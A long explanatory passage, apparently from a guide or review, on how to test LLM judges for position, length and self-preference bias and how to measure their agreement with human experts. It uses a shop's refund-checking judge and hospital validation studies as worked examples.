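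The problem gets much worse when the answers are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare similar-length summaries of 200 news articles. Between 24% and 53% of the choices changed with the order of the summaries, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Allowing them to answer "equal" and making them work through separate criteria reduced the disagreement between orders by 44–65%.

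A judge that shows little position bias on one task may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight position preference in Norman and colleagues' test. But on a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 comparisons in which the same model changed its choice when the order was swapped, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second.

*Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that a judge may be able to identify a flaw even when its choice depends on the order of the options. Its judges had to choose between a sound research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose correctly in only one order, but in 92% of those cases its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw. Running both orders and having a person review the disagreements would catch many of these errors.

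The refund judge sees only one reply, so it can't favour one answer over another, but the order of its prompt could still affect its verdicts. A sensible test is to shuffle the policy rules and the worked examples, or to put the reply before the policy, and count how many verdicts change.

### Padding the answer

The evidence on whether judges favor longer outputs looks contradictory. In Zarei and colleagues' test, before they controlled length, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, and concluded that length bias has shrunk a great deal since 2023.

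Neither result isolates the effect of length, because a longer summary may win by including another important fact. When Zarei and colleagues kept the lengths nearly equal, the longer summary won 57% of the time, but matching the lengths may also have removed real differences in content.

Padding is a cleaner test. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes a worse copy of a good answer by repeating some of its sentences, then asks the judge to choose between the two. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 judgments in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The judgments covered only ten texts per language, so the difference between the languages may not replicate, but the method is easy to reuse.

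For a pass-or-fail judge, the padding should go into replies already known to be faulty. One could add three accurate sentences to the jacket reply about how to pack the parcel and where to post it. The promise of £80 is still wrong, so the verdict should still be "flag". If padding turns flags into passes, the judge is passing replies because they look thorough.

### Comparing model families

Krumdick and colleagues' judges were lenient towards their own wrong answers, and judges may also be lenient towards those of closely related models. Pass rates alone can't show this, because the related models might really be better. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) therefore looked only at criteria that an output had objectively failed, such as a unit test. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly marked these as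 met in its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few mistakes were heavily concentrated in code it had written. On instructions such as "no commas", nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

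Self-preference isn't universal, since Zarei and colleagues found none overall in their summaries. Where it does exist, hiding the author's name seems to do little. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. The judge presumably favours something about the answer itself, such as its style or a misunderstanding that both models share.

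A team with one AI system can test for this by running judges from two or three model families on the same human-labelled outputs and comparing their error recall. If the judge from the system's own family does noticeably worse, it's the wrong judge for that system, even if it is the best model overall.

### Repeating the run, and the stability trap

The last test is to run the judge several times on the same output. Frequent changes of verdict are a bad sign, but consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge and also had the strongest position bias.

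Shergadwala, of the HR software company Workday, tested whether the judges' reasons were as stable as their verdicts. Four models wrote performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees, 320 texts in all. The same four models then judged every text 90 times against yes-or-no questions, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A program extracted the core of each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and grouped matching ones. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group.

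The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. The reasons were much less consistent.

| Question | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% |
| Is the career statement within its word limit? | 30% |
| Does the career statement feel action-oriented? | 35% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Does the review contain at least two project examples? | 96% |
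| Does the review contain a required phrase? | 99% |

The word counts are the clearest failure. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next for the same text, and at least one of those numbers is made up. Both are below the 200-word limit, so the verdict stays the same and may be correct. An auditor who saw only the verdicts would have no reason to suspect that the judge can't count until a text was close enough to the limit for a miscount to change the verdict.

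The 35% is less worrying. To show that a statement is action-oriented, a judge may quote "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both can be good evidence. Shergadwala didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct, so we can't tell from the study how often unstable reasons lead to wrong verdicts. The judges included an 8-billion-parameter model and other models that are now old, and newer models may count better. Even so, Shergadwala's advice to leave counting, format checks and exact matching to code is sound, because code does them reliably.

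For most questions that the judge could settle by quoting something specific, its reasons were stable across runs, which is another argument for asking for quotes. It is worth comparing the quotes as well as the verdicts when repeating a run. If the refund judge always flags the jacket reply but cites a different rule each time, an expert should look at the case.

### When a panel of judges helps

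Taking a vote among several judges works well against random mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them make. If the same judge is run three times and slips once, the other two verdicts outvote the mistake. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families showed less self-preference than its members, though still some.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

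*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel, although a team would need labelled cases to identify that judge. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so no voting rule could have helped there. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

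Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, and on a separate set of chatbot answers the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes. Kohli also cites a study of over 350 models, which found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. So a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks, as *JuryProbe* also found when its panels accepted altered numbers.

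### Agreement with each other and agreement with people

Judges can also agree with each other because they share preferences that people don't have. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) examined this with 42 judges, using questions and answers in Indian languages. Of the 42, 27 were trained or specially prompted variants of other models. Five of the judges covered the eight-language part of the data, where three people had rated every answer.

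For linguistic acceptability, the average correlation between two judges was 0.36, the same as between two people, but between a judge and a person it was only 0.21. The results for spotting hallucinations (made-up content) were similar. Judges came much closer to people on task quality, which depends on requirements that can be checked. There, the correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42, compared with 0.47 between two people.

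The "geometry" in the title refers to treating each set of scores as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the two sets of scores, so arrows 60 degrees apart mean a correlation of 0.5. Averaging several judges' scores turns the combined arrow towards the direction the judges share, which may not be the direction of the human scores. Every column of the table gives approximate correlations with the mean rating of two people, converted from the study's average angles.

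| Rubric | One judge | Five judges averaged | Unlimited judges (extrapolated) | A third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Mukherjee and colleagues stress that on the last two rubrics, no number of these judges would match one additional person. Their estimates support this, but the remaining gaps are small and extrapolated from five judges, one of them the now very old GPT-4. The table also shows that averaging helped considerably. The firmer lesson is that only human ratings could show how well the judges agreed with people. Nobody could tell from the judges' agreement of 0.36 with each other whether their agreement with people would be 0.21 or much higher.

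For the refund judge, this means testing a panel on the human-labelled cases before paying for it. A second judge is useful if it catches faulty replies that the first one misses. If both miss the same ones, the money is better spent on clearer rules or more human review.

### Judges that use tools

Some judges can look for evidence themselves. If the shop's AI writes, "I have issued your refund," a judge with access to the payment system can check whether the money was sent. Reading the message alone wouldn't show this. In the survey by You and colleagues, running code and searching for information were the most common abilities of such judges.

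These abilities don't always make a judge better. You et al. compared five judges that use tools or several checking steps with three that only reason, mostly built on small models. One tool-using judge had the best overall score on two of three benchmarks and came close on the third, but most of the others did worse than the reasoning-only judges. The benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of answers, so finding outside evidence, the main reason to use tools, earns little credit.

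Every additional step takes time and money and can introduce errors. A search may return a poor source, or the judge may misread a good one. Retrieved text can also contain instructions that manipulate the judge. The judge should have read-only access, because it could do serious damage if it were able to change records.

In the refund case, the shop knows in advance that the judge will need the order and the payment status. A program can fetch both every time and give them to the judge, which is cheaper and easier to audit than letting the judge search. Tools are more useful when the evidence varies from case to case, such as when a judge checks the claims in a research report. The judge should then keep a record of what it looked up so a person can repeat the search.

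## Measuring whether the judge agrees with human assessors

The refund judge's prompt is now final. Before the policy specialists stop reading the replies it passes, the shop needs to know how often the judge's verdicts match theirs.

### Running the study

A validation study of this kind has five steps.

1. Draw replies at random from real traffic, leaving out any that the team used to write or tune the prompt. Invented replies mostly contain mistakes that somebody has already thought of.
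2. Have at least two specialists label every reply on their own, using the judge's rubric and source material. Don't show them the judge's verdict, since a person who has just read "pass" next to a well-chosen quote will be inclined to agree.
3. Save these first labels and calculate how often the specialists agree.
4. Let the specialists discuss the replies they disagreed about, still without the judge's verdict, and settle on a label where they can. Write down whether the cause was a slip, an unclear rule or a real difference of opinion.
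5. Compare the judge with each specialist's first labels and the specialists with each other. Then compare the judge with the settled labels.

The third step has to come before the fourth because after the discussion the specialists will agree on nearly everything, even if they found the task hard. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, follows this order. Two annotators labelled each sample independently, and the researchers report how often the two agreed before the final labels were decided by consensus.

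The specialists' rate of agreement with each other is the benchmark for the judge's rate of agreement with them. If the judge agrees with each specialist on 88% of replies and the specialists agree with each other on only 86%, another specialist would probably do no better than the judge. This benchmark doesn't apply to the judge's agreement with the settled labels, because those contain fewer mistakes than one person's labels and a good judge will match them more often.

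The sample also has to contain enough errors. If 5% of replies are faulty, 100 random replies include about five faulty ones, far too few to measure error recall. If the judge catches 30 of 50 faulty replies, the 95% confidence interval for error recall still runs from about 46% to 72%. Finding 50 faulty replies by random sampling means labelling about 1,000 replies. The shop can add replies with known faults to save time, but it should report results on them separately, because changing the share of errors changes most measures of agreement.

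### Two judges that agree with people 95% of the time

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two assessors give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are faulty according to the settled labels. Judge A passes every reply, while Judge B catches 30 of the errors and raises 30 false alarms. Both judges agree with the labels on 95% of the replies, even though Judge A catches no errors.

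| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies flagged | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Sound replies flagged | 0 of 950 | 30 of 950 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.52 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Error recall | 0% | 60% |
| Error rate among passed replies | 5.0% | 2.1% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two assessors would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

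Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both assessors gave their verdicts at random in their usual proportions. The people flag 5% of replies and judge B flags 6%, so *p*ₑ = 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.896. That gives κ = (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.52. For judge A, *p*ₑ is 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the customary scale, on which agreement of 0.41–0.60 is "moderate", 0.61–0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are a poor basis for releasing replies unread. Judge B's agreement is "moderate", but it misses 20 of the 50 errors.

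Kappa also depends on how common errors are. A judge that flags 90% of faulty replies and 10% of sound ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the replies are faulty, 0.43 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are. The judge is equally good at telling the two apart in all three cases. A minimum kappa copied from another company's project therefore means little, and kappa can fall simply because the shop's AI has improved.

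Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but is less sensitive to this problem because it estimates chance agreement differently. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two assessors' flag rates. The difference mattered in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, where kappa was 0.000 for some samples because one annotator gave every item the same label, although the two annotators nearly always agreed.

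For the shop, however, AC1 has a serious flaw, because it scores judge A, which never catches an error, slightly higher than judge B. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to measure agreement but takes the sensible precaution of separately counting the relevant papers that a model wrongly excluded.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and rejects agreement coefficients for choosing a judge. It argues that they measure the consistency of two assessors when neither is the standard, whereas a judge should match the correct labels. This is persuasive if the shop has settled labels it trusts. The shop can then report error recall and the false alarm rate, neither of which changes merely because errors become rarer. Kappa and AC1 are still useful for comparing the specialists with each other.

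### Measures for scores and rankings

When verdicts are scores, the size of a disagreement matters. Suppose a specialist gives four replies scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never agree exactly, but they rank the replies in the same order.

Rank correlation measures only the order. Spearman's version correlates the two sets of ranks, and Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs that both assessors put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both equal 1 here. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

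ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between assessors + remaining variance).

This version counts the judge's scoring one point low as disagreement and gives 0.77 here. Another version leaves out the variance between assessors and would give 1, so researchers should state which one they use. If the shop releases replies that score 4 or more, the judge's lower scores mean it would release only one of these replies, while the specialist would release two.

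| Verdict format | Suitable measures | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Error recall and false alarm rate; kappa or AC1 between people | Relying on percent agreement when errors are rare |
| Choice between two outputs | Percent agreement; kappa | Leaving out ties without saying so |
| Scores on an ordered scale | Weighted kappa; intraclass correlation | Treating a near miss as a complete disagreement |
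| Ranking of outputs or systems | Spearman's or Kendall's correlation | Overlooking a judge that scores everything too high |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and its quadratic form penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Gwet's AC2 extends AC1 to give partial credit too. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document recommendation, recommends AC2 when most scores fall in one category. Ties can greatly affect agreement on pairwise choices, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' test of GPT-4.

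### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids choosing one by comparing the judge with each human assessor. The judge passes if its labels match the rest of the group's about as closely as an individual assessor's labels do.

1. At least three people label the same random sample. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 outputs are usually enough.
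2. Leave out one person. For each output, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
3. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
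4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every person, then correct for having run several tests, since each extra test is another chance of a lucky result.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose two of the shop's specialists flag the jacket reply, the third passes it, and the judge flags it. When the test leaves out the third specialist, the judge matches both of the others and the third specialist matches neither, so the judge does better. When the test leaves out one of the two who flagged the reply, the remaining two disagree, and the judge and the left-out specialist each match one of them, so they tie.

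The fifth step uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5%. With three people, the limits are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The judge wins the comparison with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every comparison with a smaller p-value.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers. The margin is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. But this makes the test most lenient for expert work, where mistakes may also be serious. They accept any margin that the user can justify, and list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons to consider. For a judge of medical or legal outputs, those consequences could justify a margin well below 0.2.

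They tried the test on ten datasets with up to six models. The table counts the models that passed with a plain prompt.

| What people labelled | Human assessors | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings in restaurant reviews | Crowd-workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | Crowd-workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | Trained annotators | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | Students | 2 of 4 |
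| Quality of prompts | Skilled volunteers | 2 of 6 |
| How two words are related | Crowd-workers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of tangram shapes | Crowd-workers | 1 of 4 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in only 2 of 18 attempts against experts, despite the wider margin, compared with 23 of 38 against everyone else. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not fully explain the gap, but it still matters to anyone who wants to replace expert reviewers. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped two models pass on the news summaries. No model passed on the MT-Bench chatbot conversations.

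The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results using a version of the test that doesn't need the same people to label every output, which suits a company whose reviewers work in shifts. The method repeatedly draws a sample of outputs with at least three human labels each, replaces one label with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement within the group changes. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%.

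Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. When Omar and colleagues used the best of several prompting techniques for each judge, the number rose to 95. The higher figure probably overstates the judges' performance, because trying several prompts gave each judge several chances to pass. Even newer judges failed more than half the time, and the result depended heavily on the task.

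### What passing does not show

A judge can pass the original test without catching any errors. Suppose three specialists label 100 replies and agree that five are faulty, but the judge labels all 100 acceptable. The judge ties with whichever specialist the test leaves out on 95 replies and loses on five. Its rate is 95% and the specialist's is 100%, a difference well within the margin of 0.2. The judge therefore wins all three comparisons, and it would still win them with a margin of 0.1.

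Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and something similar happened in their experiments. The majority label for whether a summary was consistent with its article was the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed on that criterion even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores across the whole set of summaries. Better judges failed because they gave the top score only about 30% of the time.

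Their remedy is to weight each output in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. In the example, the five faulty replies would together count as much as the 95 sound ones, so the judge's rate would fall to 50% and the judge would fail. A shop with few faulty replies should use the weighted rate and report error recall beside it. It will need far more than 100 replies, because five faulty ones are too few to estimate either measure.

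*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies the test more strictly. Its benchmark contains questions from Swiss law exams, and its judge takes the lowest of three models' scores. Three legal experts independently scored 50 randomly chosen answers from 0 to 10. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by about two points on average. The test compared the judge with each expert in turn, with no margin. The judge was closer than the expert to the other two experts' average on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, and it won all three comparisons.

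This is strong evidence that the judge can stand in for one of these experts when marking exams, but not that it knows more law than they do. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numerical scores, the best possible judge in their test always gives the average of the people's scores. A judge can therefore beat every expert by being less erratic. Fan and colleagues' judge also compared answers with a professor's model answer, so we can't infer from this result how well it would do without one.

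The result also depends on the reviewers, because a judge can pass easily against careless ones. Calderon and colleagues warn that people could choose weak reviewers on purpose, and they advise always reporting agreement among reviewers. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.2, but reviewers can meet that low threshold and still miss many errors.

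If the shop has one specialist whose verdicts it trusts, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that uses that person's labels as the standard. The test then checks whether the judge or the ordinary reviewers come closer to those labels. This variant is a better fit when the judge would replace the ordinary reviewers, but the result still depends on how accurate those reviewers are. If they catch 60% of errors, a judge that matches them will miss 40%.

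### When people disagree for good reasons

A good judge can agree with human assessors more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling. Suppose every reply has a correct verdict and two specialists each find it 90% of the time, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time. So agreement above the human level isn't suspicious in itself, and a judge that reaches 82% may be making as many mistakes as the specialists.

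This calculation assumes that each reply has one correct verdict, but some replies have two fair readings. If the shop's AI writes "you should get this money back", one specialist may read it as a promise, another may read it as a guess, and a third may think both readings are reasonable. A majority label records a 2–1 split as the same "flag" as a unanimous verdict, so the judge gets full credit if it agrees with the two specialists in the majority and none if it agrees with the one who disagreed.

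Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing assessors to choose between two labels can also hide how many of them find both reasonable. Suppose 35% of assessors choose "faulty" and 65% choose "sound". They may all be certain. Or 20% may be certain that the reply is faulty and 50% certain that it is sound, while the other 30% find either verdict reasonable and split evenly when they have to choose. In the second case, half of the assessors consider "faulty" a reasonable verdict. If the shop holds back any reply that at least half of them could reasonably call faulty, it should hold this one back, but it can't tell that from the 35% alone.

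The judge may also resolve such cases differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask assessors and judges to select every label they consider reasonable, then compare how often each group selects each label. On comments that might be toxic, this approach ranked Mistral Small as the best judge, although it had come second from last under forced choice. In the published version of the study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, they found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

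That figure depends heavily on an assumption about how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of rates based on how the models behaved. When people seldom accept both labels, the usual measures may do little harm. A good forced-choice measure did nearly as well as the new method until the assumed rate reached about 20–30%.

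Their first recommendation, which also takes the least work, is to tell assessors what to do when both labels seem reasonable. The refund judge's specification already does this for one case, because it passes replies that offer to ask a manager about an exception. The shop could add a "borderline" label for the rest and send those replies to a person. If it already has a large set of forced choices, it could collect both kinds of rating for about 100 items, which Guerdan and colleagues found recovered most of the benefit.

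It also helps to report results separately for replies the specialists agreed on unanimously and replies they split on. Fan and colleagues found that their judges differed most from the experts on answers the experts disagreed about. Disagreement with the judge on those answers is less worrying than disagreement on a reply that every specialist flagged. But if the output could be offensive or harmful, one assessor may notice something the others don't, and outvoting that person could be a mistake.

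### Breaking the figure down

Two judges can both have Judge B's error recall of 60% and still catch very different errors. Suppose that 10 of the 50 faulty replies promise money the shop doesn't owe, and the other 40 contain small misstatements. One judge might catch all 10 of the expensive errors and 20 of the small ones, while another catches one expensive error and 29 small ones. Both flag 30 of the 50, so their error recall is the same, and if they raise the same number of false alarms, so is their kappa. Only the first could safely take over most of the reading, because the second misses nine of the 10 expensive errors.

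The same problem arises with criteria. In the skin lesion test, all the models passed on features involving colour but had difficulty with shape and border. On the news summaries, no model passed overall, but most passed on coherence and relevance. A pooled result would have led people to trust the models on borders or distrust them on coherence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found that safety judges agree with each other more on some criteria than on others.

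Agreement also needs to be measured separately for each type of case. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) ran the Alternative Annotator Test separately on 72 questions that rest on a false assumption and 74 that don't. This seems wise, because a judge that assesses ordinary answers well may be bad at noticing when an answer should have corrected the question.

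Results for smaller groups are harder to interpret. If the judge catches six of the ten faulty replies in one category, the 95% confidence interval for its error recall runs from about 31% to 83%. Some groups will also contain almost no errors, which lowers kappa. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) shows kappa dropping towards zero in groups of similar search queries where nearly every document had the same label. Applying the Alternative Annotator Test in five categories also gives the judge five chances to pass by luck, so Calderon and colleagues advise correcting for multiple comparisons and reporting how many categories the judge passed.

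The shop should therefore choose a few categories before it sees the results, starting with the errors that would cost it most. It can look for extra examples of these in old complaints and refund disputes, and use them to test whether the judge recognises such errors, though not to estimate how common they are.

### Agreement with people and correctness

Even excellent agreement leaves some doubt about how often the judge is right. Suppose a specialist gives the correct verdict on 90% of replies, and the judge agrees with the specialist on 90%. The judge could be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. It is always right if every disagreement is the specialist's mistake, but right only 80% of the time if every disagreement is its own, because it then also shares all of the specialist's mistakes.

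Reviewing the disagreements narrows this range. An experienced specialist can decide which verdict was right in each case, without being told which one came from the judge. Luo and Gao had to correct some of their human labels, so the shop should expect mistakes in both the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

This review can't find errors that the judge and the people share. For example, a hurried specialist and the judge could both miss the error in the jacket reply, and the study would count that as agreement. To find such cases, the shop can take a random sample of replies that the judge and the people all passed and check them more thoroughly than usual, with the order record open and no time limit. If a customer later wins a dispute over a refund decision that both the specialist and the judge accepted, the shop should correct the label and look for similar replies.

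## What tests against expert reviewers have found

Hospitals have begun to run studies like the one the shop needs, using clinicians instead of policy specialists. Two appeared in the autumn of 2026, one from the Mayo Clinic in the United States and one from University Hospital Essen in Germany. In each study, the judge that caught the most errors missed about one in ten. The Mayo researchers concluded that a judge like theirs could help monitor an AI assistant, but the Essen researchers concluded that theirs could not safely replace the experts.

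### Answers to surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on AIVA, an AI assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with AIVA about matters such as fasting, medication and expected symptoms.

Two physicians from a group of three independently read each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion. They sorted the exchanges into four categories: good answers to questions within the assistant's remit, faulty answers to such questions, correct refusals of questions outside the remit (such as those about insurance), and wrongful engagement with those questions. Incomplete answers and needless advice to seek emergency care counted as faulty.

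The judge then sorted the same exchanges without a reference answer. It saw the patient's question, the assistant's answer, the type of operation and the passages the assistant had retrieved. It could also draw on a separate collection of approved clinical guidance, which could reveal guidance the assistant had failed to retrieve. Where no guidance applied, the judge used general medical knowledge. The researchers refined its prompt on 132 invented questions and then left it unchanged for the real ones.

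The judge chose the same category as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Collaco and colleagues also report how well it told faulty answers from correct ones, which is what a reviewer mainly wants to know. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" of 94.6% is the share of correct answers that the judge passed. The table rearranges their counts so that errors are the positive case.

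| | Physicians: faulty | Physicians: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| Judge passes the answer | 35 | 878 | 913 |
| Total | 357 | 928 | 1,285 |

The judge caught 90.2% of errors and wrongly flagged 5.4% of sound outputs. This is a much better result than that of Han and colleagues' judge of solar-cell answers, which caught almost the same share of errors but flagged a third of the sound answers.

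### What reading only the flagged answers would save

If the physicians had read only the 372 flagged answers instead of all 1,285, they would have done 71% less reading and still found 322 of the 357 errors. They would have missed the other 35, which were 9.8% of all the errors and 3.8% of the 913 passed answers. A random selection of 372 answers would have contained only about 103 errors.

Without any review, about 278 of every 1,000 answers are faulty. If physicians read only the flagged answers and corrected every error they found, about 27 faulty answers would remain. That would be a large improvement for a hospital that can't review every answer, but worse than current practice for one that already does.

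The judge in this study also reviewed answers after patients had already received them. To protect patients, the hospital would have to hold the flagged answers, 29% of the total, until a physician was free. Someone asking at midnight whether to take a tablet before surgery might not be able to wait.

The validation itself took 2,570 readings, not counting any discussion, because two physicians each read 1,285 exchanges. Reading only the flagged answers saves about 710 readings per 1,000 exchanges, so it would make up for the validation after about 3,600 exchanges. That is a modest number for a busy assistant, but a hospital that changed its assistant every month might never reach it.

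The calculation also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If only 5% of its answers were faulty and the judge's two rates stayed the same, physicians would read about 96 of every 1,000 answers and would miss about five faulty ones among the other 904. More than half of the flags would be false alarms.

### What the Mayo figures leave open

Collaco and colleagues examined the 50 false alarms. In half of them, the judge flagged the answer as incomplete or not specific enough, for instance because a patient had asked about timing and the reply didn't give any. In another ten, it flagged overly cautious or generic emergency advice. A physician might reasonably let such answers pass, but some of the flags seem fair, so some of the time spent reviewing them would be useful.

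The 35 missed errors received no such examination, although a hospital would most need to understand them before it stopped checking every answer. The category counts give a little information about them. In 23 cases, the judge accepted a faulty answer to a question within the assistant's remit. In seven, the assistant declined a question that the physicians thought it should have handled, and the judge marked the refusal as correct. In the other five, the assistant answered a question outside its remit and the judge accepted the answer as good.

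These counts don't measure how serious the errors were. Omitting when to remove a dressing would count as one error, and so would giving the wrong advice about a blood thinner. A hospital could tolerate 35 errors of the first kind far more easily than one or two of the second.

Collaco and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the assistant and the judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges are more likely to accept their own wrong answers, so a judge from another family might have missed fewer errors, but Collaco and colleagues didn't test one. The exchanges also weren't fully independent, because each patient contributed more than 11 on average. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their confidence intervals too narrow.

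### Four kinds of clinical text at Essen

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that a German hospital could run on its own computers, since European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. The judges evaluated four kinds of German text that clinicians had already assessed. The study tested six open-weight models with a plain prompt, with detailed rules and with worked examples, as well as a majority vote among three of the models.

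| Text | What the clinicians did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scored seven criteria from 1 to 5 | 105 summaries |
| AI summaries of nursing records | Scored eight criteria and answered two yes-or-no questions | 97 summaries |
| Discharge summaries | Compared a human-written version with an AI version | 35 pairs |
| AI letters explaining cancer specialists' recommendations to patients | Marked errors and graded their severity | 710 sections |

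The article describes formats in which a judge receives one or two texts and a criterion such as "Does the section contain an error?" This description doesn't mention the medical record behind the text. If the judges didn't have the record, they could have noticed a contradiction or a false medical statement, but not a plausible, invented scan finding.

For each format, the researchers took a judge that had agreed well with the clinicians and worked out what would change if its verdicts replaced theirs. When giving scores, gpt-oss-120b with worked examples chose a different category from the clinicians 57.2% of the time. Most of its errors on a given criterion were in the same direction. It scored the report summaries 1.31 points too high for brevity and 0.66 points too high for accuracy. A hospital that released every summary the judge scored at least 4 for accuracy would therefore release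 many that its clinicians would have scored lower.

The 57.2% is hard to interpret without a comparable human figure, because clinicians also differ from one another. On the report summaries, the human benchmark was an average error of about half a point. On the nursing summaries, most judges did about as well as the human benchmark. The consistent overrating of accuracy is therefore more worrying than the total number of changed scores.

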